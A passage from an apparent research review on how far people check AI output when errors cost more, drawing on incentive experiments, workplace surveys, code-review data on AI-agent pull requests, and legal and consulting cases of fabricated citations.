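| Habit or disposition | Some people check nearly everything and others nearly nothing, whatever the summary is like | Yazan and colleagues found that 145 of 199 people consulted ordinary web pages always or never, but in one short session |
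| An accurate view of low error rates or stakes | Checking follows the chance and cost of an error, and ignores speed and polish | People checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but often misjudged when it was wrong |

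## Whether people check more when errors cost more

Under Lijo's rule, the same AI draft deserves a longer check when a missed error would do more harm. At least one interviewee in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reported doing roughly this, and also checking more when they couldn't judge an answer from their own knowledge. To find out whether people do what they say, researchers need to change the consequences of an error while keeping the AI's answers the same. Several teams have tried this, nearly always by paying more for right answers or deducting money for wrong ones, but most measured how much people relied on the AI's answers rather than how much they checked them.

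### Bigger bonuses and easier checks

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that people weigh the mental effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. For example, they noted that people rarely choose a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss. This explanation of overreliance became known as the cost-benefit account. Researchers have often attributed overreliance to cognitive bias or misplaced trust instead.

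The researchers tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers counted how many of the wrong suggestions each participant accepted. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would still agree with a quarter of them on average.

Three of the five experiments varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer. When the AI gave only its answer, people accepted more wrong suggestions for medium-sized mazes than for small ones. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer if the AI also highlighted its path, since they could see where a wrong path went through a wall. Describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted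 no wrong suggestions.

In another experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes, earning 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. Making the check easier seems to have helped more than raising the bonus. Half of the participants also saw the highlighted path, and its estimated effect was more than two and a half times that of the larger bonus.

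This result is hard to reconcile with an extreme version of the proportional-effort hypothesis, in which production effort alone determines how much people check, because the AI took no longer to produce its suggestions when the bonus was larger. The result is consistent with a milder version, in which people respond to both stakes and production effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not vary how long the AI seemed to have worked, and neither did the researchers in the other experiments on stakes described below.

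The experiment is also limited as evidence about how stakes affect checking. Each participant saw only about four wrong suggestions, two at each bonus. The researchers had everyone work for both bonuses in one session because people judge sums of money against a reference point. Fifty cents may seem generous mainly to someone who has just been working for 1 cent, so people who face only one level of stakes might respond less. Participants could also avoid the wrong suggestions by ignoring the AI and solving the maze themselves, which isn't the same as checking its answer.

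Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, expressed a similar trade-off as a formula. Suppose a right answer earns γ (gamma), a wrong one costs β (beta), and working out the answer takes effort worth λ (lambda). If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, it pays to accept the AI's answer whenever:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, and working out the answer feels like $1 of effort. If being right instead of wrong is worth $5, that effort is equivalent to 20 percentage points of accuracy. The AI then needs to be right only 70% of the time, so the person should accept its answer. If being right is worth $20, the AI needs to be right 85% of the time, so the person should do the work. The better choice changes at $10, where a 10-point better chance of being right is worth exactly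 $1. Even a well-informed person will therefore sometimes accept an answer they could probably have improved on, but this happens less often when the stakes are higher.

Holstein and colleagues then ran an experiment that varied what participants were paid for but kept the maximum pay at £1.80. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for every right answer. Another earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to work out the answer themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had worked out the answer themselves on an image where the AI was unsure.

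The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved performance, while the flat bonus led people to put earning the bonus ahead of getting the answer right. So how an organisation rewards people can change how much they rely on an AI, even if the total reward stays the same. But the targeted bonus requires a record of who worked independently, which the experimenters had and an employer often doesn't.

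### Higher stakes or a better idea of the error rate

When researchers raise the stakes, they sometimes also give people information about how likely errors are. This makes the best-known result on incentives and chatbots hard to interpret. That result comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own judgment. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, as they might to a calculator, but keep reasoning about it themselves.

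Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chatbot running GPT-4o appeared beside nearly every question, and participants could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the questions and confidently argue for the tempting wrong one on the rest.

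In the first experiment (359 participants), people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't. They consulted it on about half of the questions and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them.

Another experiment tested whether people would follow fewer wrong answers if they had more reason to be careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. The other 212 got neither bonuses nor feedback. The table shows each group's results.

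| Measure | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right answers followed after consulting the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Questions right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Questions right when the chatbot was accurate | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Questions right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

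Payment and feedback together made participants reject wrong answers about twice as often, and didn't make them reject right ones more often. But participants still followed most of the wrong answers they received.

Shaw and Nave gave the same people both payment and feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Feedback alone could have helped by showing participants who followed the chatbot that some of its answers were wrong. Someone who learns that an AI is wrong half the time should check it much more, even if the stakes haven't changed. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues also fixed more hidden defects after feedback. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving some participants only the money and others only the feedback.

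The last row of the table suggests that much of the improvement came from thinking harder about the problems in general. Each participant answered one question without the chatbot, and those with payment and feedback did 22 percentage points better on it. Compared with these unaided scores, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was about 19 points lower in the group with payment and feedback and 12 points lower in the other group. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one unaided question, but it doesn't suggest that payment and feedback made access to a faulty chatbot less harmful.

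People can also follow a wrong answer without surrendering their judgment. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without it got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone who works out that the ball costs 10 cents and then sees the chatbot agree has checked its answer against their own work, even though the check didn't catch the error. Shaw and Nave still count such cases as surrender, because they measure whether a participant who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answer.

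In another experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants less time to check by limiting them to 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy both with and without the chatbot. It did not clearly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

A driving experiment also changed both the cost of an error and its likelihood, but it did measure monitoring. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car, where they could watch YouTube. On the first drive, the weather was sunny and the automation worked reliably. On the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes drifted slightly towards the lane markings, and the researchers told drivers that half of their pay depended on their performance. People monitored the driving more on the second drive, trusted the automation less, and took manual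 control more often.

The extra monitoring is a sensible response to risk, but the drivers may have been responding to the chance of an accident rather than how bad it would be. A car that drifts seems more likely to fail, whatever the driver stands to lose. All the drivers also took the two drives in the same order, so the extra monitoring could partly reflect experience with the simulator. On a third drive, the automation swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Monitoring rose as soon as this began and fell as soon as it ended.

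### Confidence in wrong answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied the stakes without adding feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so following it could not be a good strategy. Participants could always decline to answer.

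Two of the experiments involved no bonuses or penalties. In one, people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask for it. In the other, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The remaining three experiments added stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the first of these, with 812 people, the researchers explained the payment rule once at the start. In the next, with 843 people, they repeated it at every question. In the last, with 853 people, they also repeated it but showed the advice automatically instead of on request.

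| Experiment and group | "I don't know", without stakes | "I don't know", with stakes | Right answers, without stakes | Right answers, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once, no AI | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Rule stated once, AI on request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Rule repeated, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Rule repeated, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Rule repeated, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
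| Rule repeated, AI shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Higher stakes led people with access to the AI to give more right answers in all three experiments and, when they had a choice, to ask for less advice. Requests fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six when the researchers stated the rule once, and from 5.3 to 4.5 when they repeated it. People can avoid the AI's errors by asking for less advice, without checking anything. But in the last experiment, participants couldn't avoid the advice and their share of right answers still doubled, so some of them must have gone against what the AI told them.

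Repeating the payment rule may have made people more willing to say "I don't know". Stakes had no significant effect on that willingness in the first experiment, where the researchers stated the rule once, but did in the second, where they repeated it. However, in the first experiment only, they also asked participants how confident they were, which may have encouraged guessing.

Even with stakes, AI advice made people far less likely to say "I don't know." Stakes made that answer somewhat more common. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence that it did.

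People's confidence may explain why the money had so little effect. When money was at stake, participants without AI advice rated their confidence at 38 out of 100 on average, and those with advice rated theirs at 74. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone with a better than even chance of being right. If we read the ratings as probabilities, the typical participant with AI advice was right to answer given that confidence, but the confidence itself was mistaken.

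That mistake cost people money. Going by the figures in the table, people with AI advice in the first experiment that repeated the rule would have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

Lijo's rule shows why higher stakes don't correct this kind of over-trust. The user in the earlier example, who believed that 1% of drafts were wrong when 10% were, checked for about 11.5 minutes too little. If a missed error wastes 6,000 minutes instead of 600, this user checks for about 12 minutes when 24 would be right. The check is much longer but still about 11.5 minutes too short.

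Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice much worse than most people would expect. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, often got the questions right, although all of them failed on the hardest one. Someone used to helpful chatbots had little reason to suspect that this advice would be wrong nearly every time. The experiments therefore show how people respond to stakes when they badly misjudge an AI, and people may respond differently with one that is usually right.

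### More effort without better checking

People who care more about avoiding an error may work harder without finding more errors. In an experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if its "X-ray" showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged them again with suggestions from an AI, which was wrong on 12.

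For the 24 participants in the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and they expected a £1.50 bonus if they got at least 75% of the diagnoses right. For the 28 in the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and the interface displayed a warning. They expected a £4.50 bonus if they got at least 90% right. Less accurate participants in both groups expected a reduced bonus or none, although Johnson later paid everyone the full £4.50.

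When they had the AI's suggestions, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions. This is the opposite of what Johnson had predicted and of what Vasconcelos and colleagues found with mazes.

The sample is too small to support much confidence in the reversal. With 52 people and 12 wrong suggestions each, a few unusually trusting participants in one group could have produced this small-to-medium difference. Johnson also looked at cases where a participant had been right alone and the AI then suggested the wrong diagnosis. The median participant kept the right answer in 42% of these cases at low stakes and 33% at raised stakes, a difference that was not quite significant.

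Johnson also examined how the time spent on each of these cases related to the outcome. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their right answer, with the odds roughly tripling for each extra standard deviation of time. In the raised-stakes group, extra time seems to have made almost no difference. The reported odds ratios are 3.09 for time at low stakes and 0.32 for the change under raised stakes, and multiplying them gives about 1. Johnson, however, concludes that under raised stakes, people deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer.

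Time spent is a poor measure of how well people check, because extra minutes help only if a person uses them to look at something that could expose the error. Johnson's participants could look again at the same X-ray and try to recall the symptoms, or consult the tutorial if they had downloaded it. Johnson suggests that they may have found their own judgments hard to validate and, under pressure, deferred to the AI, perhaps because this spread the responsibility. Someone about to sign a contract is more likely to catch an error by spending ten more minutes reading the contract than by rereading the AI's summary.

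The raised-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake, since the median participant in each group gave the task's importance the highest possible rating. Johnson also changed the bonus, the accuracy target, the story about the disease and the warning at once, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. Anyone who copied the AI would get 70% of the diagnoses right. Under the bonus rules and accuracy targets that participants read, this would earn a low-stakes participant about £1 and a raised-stakes participant nothing. The raised-stakes group therefore had a stronger financial reason to depart from the AI, which makes their greater reliance on it more surprising.

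The stakes also applied to the whole session, so no X-ray mattered more than any other. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to decide which outputs to check closely, as when someone asks an AI casual questions all morning and signs a contract in the afternoon. Johnson's experiment compares people working under different stakes and doesn't test whether one person can direct more checking to the decisions that matter most. The maze experiment came closer to testing this because each participant worked for both bonuses.

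### What a few cents can stand for

Experimenters often use small payments in place of real consequences. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 papers on decision-making with AI, found that 36 gave a reason for using incentives, mostly to make the experiment more like real life. One paper described its incentives as a way to "simulate stakes".

The table estimates how much time such payments justify spending on checks. For all three tasks, it uses the rate that Vasconcelos and colleagues normally paid participants, which was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. The times are upper limits because they assume that a check always corrects a wrong answer.

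| Task | Gain from correcting a wrong answer | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Average value of a check | Time worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, small bonus | 1 cent | About 20% | 0.2 cents | Less than a second |
| Mazes, large bonus | 50 cents | About 20% | 10 cents | 30 seconds |
| Reasoning questions, with payment | 20 cents and a lottery entry | About 50% | 10 cents and half a lottery entry | 30 seconds or slightly more |
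| Film questions, with stakes | 20 cents | Nearly all | Nearly 20 cents | About a minute |

Participants who accepted every suggestion when the bonus was 1 cent were using their time reasonably, at least financially. When they became more careful for 50 cents, they may have moved from one sensible level of checking to another. The maze experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond to stakes, but not that they check too little.

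The case that participants underinvested in checking is stronger for the film questions, where looking up the answer could have been worth a minute of their time. But participants did not know that the AI was nearly always wrong. If their average confidence of 74 out of 100 reflected what they believed, a search would have seemed worth only about 15 seconds. They may also have thought the researchers wanted them to answer without looking anything up.

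Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone consulted other sources, and they recommend that future studies do so. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that researchers should let people decide whether and how to consult a live AI, to see what people ask and whether they follow the answer. That would be more realistic than showing everyone the same advice. But a chat log doesn't record someone working through a problem on paper or opening the original document.

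The stakes in these experiments are also far lower than in most professional work. At 20 cents a minute, the 50-cent bonus is worth two and a half minutes of a participant's time. The error in the example used for Lijo's rule wastes 600 minutes, which is 240 times as long. Professionals who could lose a client or a licence might be much more careful than people who could lose 10 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their task as low-stakes and warn that their findings may not apply where errors have serious consequences, partly because people weigh losses differently from gains.

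Experiments that use small payments could also exaggerate how strongly people respond to stakes at work. Participants know the payment rule in advance, and each right answer reliably earns them money. At work, an error may go unnoticed, or it may be discovered much later and harm someone else.

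## What records of AI use at work show about checking

People who use AI at work can lose far more to an error than the few cents at stake in most experiments, so their behavior at work is better evidence of whether people check properly when an error matters. But researchers who study real work seldom know how often the AI was wrong, and someone who checks silently leaves no record of it.

### What workers say they do

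In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported thinking critically in 555 of them (59%).

The 555 cases may include some in which people did not check the output, because their examples of critical thinking included setting a goal, rewording a prompt and changing the tone of an email. Comparing output with outside sources was mentioned by 114 people, looking up references that the AI had given by 23, and testing output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran without errors, by 125. These groups may overlap.

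The more confident people were that the AI could do a task, the less likely they were to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds, so someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking at one level of confidence would have about a 43% chance one level up. People who were confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's answer, were more likely to report critical thinking.

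We would expect this if people check less when they believe errors are rarer. But Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's answers were right, so the confidence may have been justified. Checking less could also raise confidence, since people who don't look closely miss the errors that would have lowered it.

The table lists several reasons participants gave for not thinking critically, with the number who gave each reason and the part of the decision to check that it corresponds to.

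| Reason | Participants (of 319) | Part of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | Believed error rate |
| They found the output hard to inspect, often because they lacked the knowledge | 58 | Cost of checking |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 | Stakes |
| They had no time | 44 | Value of the user's time |
| The output was secondary to their goal | 14 | Stakes |
| It was not part of their job | 11 | Who catches or pays for the error |

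None of these reasons is that the work took the AI little time or effort. This is weak evidence against the proportional-effort hypothesis, because people may not notice such a motive in themselves. Speed may also matter indirectly. One sales representative, who risked being fired for missing a daily quota, used AI to save time and so had little time to think about the result. People in a hurry are more likely to choose a fast tool, and they would check less whatever tool they used.

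Participants' most common reason for thinking critically, given by 116 people, was to avoid a bad outcome. A pharmacist, for example, double-checked documents about professional development because a mistake could lead to suspension.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* is based on a written online survey. Most participants said they always or selectively verified output, and a quarter of the 187 who used language models described basing their checking on the likely consequences of an error. One wrote that they trusted ChatGPT completely when a wrong answer was fine, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

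Such accounts probably make people seem more responsive to stakes than they are. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they always verified output but also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. People are also more likely to remember checking an important essay than accepting dozens of routine answers. Someone who skipped a check can decide afterwards that the task was trivial. In both surveys, the same person reported whether they had checked and how much the task mattered, so this excuse would look like a sensible decision to skip a low-stakes check.

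The surveys may have affected the answers. Lee and colleagues gave participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, before asking what they did. In the other survey, some people seem to have lost trust only when the questionnaire showed them an example of a false answer. The wording of questions also matters. Only 11% of participants in that survey said they never verified output, but its paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

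In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academics using chatbots for research tasks they had already planned, without telling them beforehand that the study was about checking. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for something like a paper or thesis. This can be a good way to avoid checking information that never gets used, but each session lasted only an hour, so the researchers could not see whether the later checks took place.

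Six participants noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it made no difference. But the same person checked where a paper's data came from, because understanding the dataset was the purpose of the task. This is direct evidence, though from one person, of a user deciding what to check by how much an error would matter.

Other behaviour was harder to justify. Participants selectively checked summaries of papers they knew but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers unchecked, even though a reader who doesn't know a paper is less likely to spot an error without opening it. Another participant checked a quotation, found it correct, and left the next two unchecked. Only four people in the study summarised papers, so Visani Scozzi and colleagues can show that this behaviour happens but not how often.

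### How projects review AI-written code

Software projects keep much better records. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can propose a change to a project by opening a "pull request", which others can discuss before the project accepts, or "merges", the change. AI coding agents now open pull requests too, so researchers can compare how projects treat changes from agents and from people.

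*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. But most of the gap in review rates between agents' and people's pull requests disappeared when the researchers looked only at projects that had both.

| Measure | Agents, all projects | Agents, shared projects | People, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
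| Pull requests with no recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Pull requests where a person took part in the review | 16% | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed pull requests where only people took part | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 28% | 26% | 2% |

In the same projects, people took part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as human changes. The 61% figure therefore seems to reflect where people use agents more than how each project treats agents' changes. If reviewers closely matched their attention to how much effort a change took to produce, we would expect a large difference within projects.

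People acted differently in those reviews, though. About a quarter of their comments on agents' changes told an AI tool to do something, such as fix an error. The reviewer may have read the change carefully before writing such a comment, or written it instead of reading carefully. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review could be as brief as "looks good to me", and the comment counts miss any reviewer who read every line and approved the change without commenting.

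Projects have also become less likely to merge agents' changes without human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* includes a study of 2,860 GitHub projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, close to the share for human changes, which held steady at 14%. Agents wrote code quickly throughout this period, so speed alone cannot explain how much review their work got.

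The same paper cites seemingly contrary research by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes over time and commented less. Both trends could be real if more projects require a review while reviewers become less careful.

It is also debatable who counts as an independent reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that in an average project, the developer who requested an agent-written change was the only person involved in reviewing it 40% of the time. For human-written changes, the author was the only person involved 22% of the time. Independent review is more common for AI code than for human code if the agent counts as the author and the developer as an independent reviewer, but much rarer if the agent is just a tool and the developer is reviewing their own work.

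Projects merged agents' changes faster than human ones. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while for human changes it rose from about five hours to eight. But these times mostly measure waiting. A developer who has just asked an agent for a change may be there to look at it straight away, whereas a colleague's change can sit overnight before anyone opens it.

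Other studies disagree on whether AI code gets a lighter review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found similar review times for agents' and people's changes. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged agents' changes faster but commented on them more, though both differences were negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction.

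### Whether review followed size or risk

Larger changes generally take longer to check and have more room for errors. According to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), the number of reviews and comments a change gets tracks its size more closely than its time to merge does. But in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) found that size and the other information available when a pull request opens only modestly predicted how many comments it got or how long it took to merge. They suggest that much depends on who is available and on each team's habits.

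Very large changes may wait longer for review. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, by Kraishan (2026), the median change by Anthropic's Claude Code was 495 lines long, compared with 61 to 96 for the other four agents. Claude Code's changes waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first review by a person, compared with one to four hours for the others. Reviewers may have been putting off a big job, and the delay doesn't measure how carefully they did it.

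The best sign that reviewers respond to risk comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which suggests that projects decide which AI-written changes to review by how risky they seem. In projects that merged some changes without review, nobody reviewed 69% of AI agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The unreviewed share of human changes was between 8% and 14% for every type.

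This would make sense if errors in tests did less harm. An error in a test doesn't directly break the product, but a test that passes when it should fail can hide later errors. The types of change also differ in size and in how easily software can check them, so perceived risk may not be the only reason for the pattern.

### Errors that got through review

If reviewers check AI code too little, more errors should turn up after merging. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later changes that repaired a merged change within 30 days. People and an AI judge decided whether each later change fixed an error the earlier one introduced. Over the same period, 3.7% of AI agents' merged changes and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes.

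Under Lijo's rule, a well-judged check lets errors through at the same rate no matter how often the author makes them. So if all changes by agents and people were worth checking, with equal stakes and equal difficulty of checking, the gap would suggest that reviewers check agents' changes too little relative to people's.

But developers may give agents less important tasks. Errors in agents' work may also take less effort to repair, since agents wrote 70% of the fixes to their own merged changes. If an agent can repair an error within minutes of someone noticing it, finding the error before merging matters less, and a higher rate of fixes might be reasonable.

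Kraishan found a different pattern in other data on defects, after looking for signs that maintainers had undone a merged change within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for people's changes, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for an agent called Devin, while the other three agents did not differ detectably from people. Codex's pull requests were also the least likely to have review records, at about 5%. Perhaps maintainers knew that Codex's changes needed little checking, or gave it easy tasks, or perhaps nobody looked closely enough to find the errors before or after merging.

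The results depend heavily on the measure. Codex had the lowest rate of undone changes in Kraishan's data but the highest rate of follow-up fixes, 5.5%, in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Kraishan identified undone changes from the messages attached to later edits of the same file, so some of those edits may have undone a different change. Both studies also count only errors that somebody found.

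Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits, or saved steps, had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers could therefore treat a large number of commits as a warning sign rather than as evidence of careful work. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran automated quality checks on 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and projects had accepted and merged, and concluded that merging does not reliably indicate good code.

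### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

Records of ordinary work rarely include a correct answer to compare with, but the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants did. GPT-4 did badly on its task, which looked like ordinary consulting work. Lijo gives the results for the three groups.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
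| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The same research also included tasks that GPT-4 could do well, and consultants who used it on those tasks were 25% faster and produced better work. Consultants had no easy way to tell these tasks from a similar-looking one on which using the AI was a bad idea.

The results could mean that participants trusted GPT-4 too much but, as Lijo points out, they could also mean that participants judged its error rate accurately and had little at stake. The group that got the overview of prompting was the fastest and the least accurate, which would make sense if the overview made them more confident.

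But Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared consultants with and without AI, not consultants with different beliefs about its error rate. The times also cover the whole task, so they don't show how much anyone checked. Some consultants may have checked GPT-4's reasoning at length but missed its errors because they found it persuasive.

### Failures in court and consultancy

The stakes in a lawsuit are real. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. In 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a document in a New York federal court that cited several non-existent cases. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. The judge, Kevin Castel, explained in a written opinion how this had happened.

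Schwartz told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. He had asked it whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. He did not compare that answer with another source, so this doesn't count as a check in the sense used here. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the document for flow and grammar and signed it without looking up any of the cases. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

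Schwartz's mistake seems to have come more from underestimating how often ChatGPT makes errors than from indifference to the stakes. LoDuca relied on Schwartz's research and may have assumed that Schwartz had checked it. Neither man attributed his mistake to how quickly ChatGPT had answered.

Many similar decisions have followed. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases involving AI-invented material by the end of 2025, and it has grown since.

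Consultancies have had similar failures. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay the government the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The contract was for a report on a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients, and an academic had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The corrected version removed those citations and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The government department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

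These cases show that high stakes don't guarantee a check, even among professionals whose work requires accuracy. They can't show how common the problem is, because lawyers who find and remove false citations before filing don't appear in them. Five hundred bad filings would be 0.05% of a million prepared with AI, but 10% of 5,000. The number of decisions can also rise because more lawyers use AI, or because opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases, even if each lawyer checks as carefully as before.

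The cases that come to light also involve an error that is unusually easy to detect, because anyone with access to a legal database can confirm that a cited case doesn't exist. An AI's subtle misdescription of a real case is harder to catch and may never lead to a sanction.

### Costs passed to other people

Users may check AI output less than their employers or clients would want because someone else often bears the consequences of an unchecked error. *AI Debt* (2026) compares unverified AI output to a debt that one person takes on and another often has to repay. Judges, teachers, managers, clients and colleagues are among those who have to check, correct or reject the work.

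In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers spent time searching for cases that did not exist, and the court had to ask another court's clerk whether one of the cases was real. Castel's opinion lists the opposing party's wasted time and money among the harms, along with the time taken from the court's other work. The $5,000 fine went to the court, so it did not compensate Avianca for the search.

Good measurements of the time spent reviewing and fixing AI-generated code are hard to find. The 11.8% increase in review rounds for such code doesn't show how much time was added, because nobody knows how long each round took. In an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own projects with and without AI. According to Lijo's analysis, they spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task fixing problems after review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes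 when they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, and it leaves out the time reviewers spent finding the problems.

The figures from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggest that AI doesn't always leave people with more repairs to make. Agents' merged changes needed more fixes than human ones, but agents wrote most of those fixes. People wrote 27% of the fixes to agents' changes and 89% of the fixes to human changes, or about 16 fixes per 1,000 agent changes and 24 per 1,000 human changes, although the two periods were not quite the same. Someone still had to notice each error, and perhaps review the repair.

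Some open-source projects now try to shift the work of checking back to contributors. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes their policies, which generally allow AI assistance but require people to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result. Projects with such policies tend to have more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review. That discussion may catch more errors, but it also takes more of reviewers' time.

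For the consultants' task, Lijo calculates how much time an error would have to waste to cancel out the time saved. The group with GPT-4 and the overview of prompting saved 11.5 minutes each and made 24.5 more errors per 100 answers, so using the AI was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer with less than about 47 minutes of work. If each wrong answer wasted 600 minutes of a client's time, a consultant would have saved 11.5 minutes but wasted an average of 147 more minutes of the client's time.

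## Interfaces that make users pause before accepting

Accepting an AI draft usually takes one click, whether the draft is a casual answer or a court filing. Some designers therefore add friction, a deliberate obstacle or pause before users can continue.

Friction could increase checking in two ways. First, it can interrupt automatic acceptance. Someone who has approved fifty good summaries may click "accept" on the next one without really deciding to, and an obstacle gives them a moment to decide. Second, it reduces the extra time that checking takes. If the interface makes a signer wait ten seconds before continuing, the signer can use those seconds to check without finishing any later.

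A ten-second pause gives users little time to check a long document. In Lijo's example, where an error takes five minutes to find on average, a ten-second check finds about 3% of errors. A short pause is more useful for an answer that people can check in seconds, such as a choice between two options. With a contract, a pause helps mainly if it leads the signer to start a longer check.

The table shows four kinds of friction that a company could add to an AI contract summary.

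| Kind of friction | What happens to the signer | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Pause before the answer | The summary takes thirty seconds to appear | The signer can start reading the contract |
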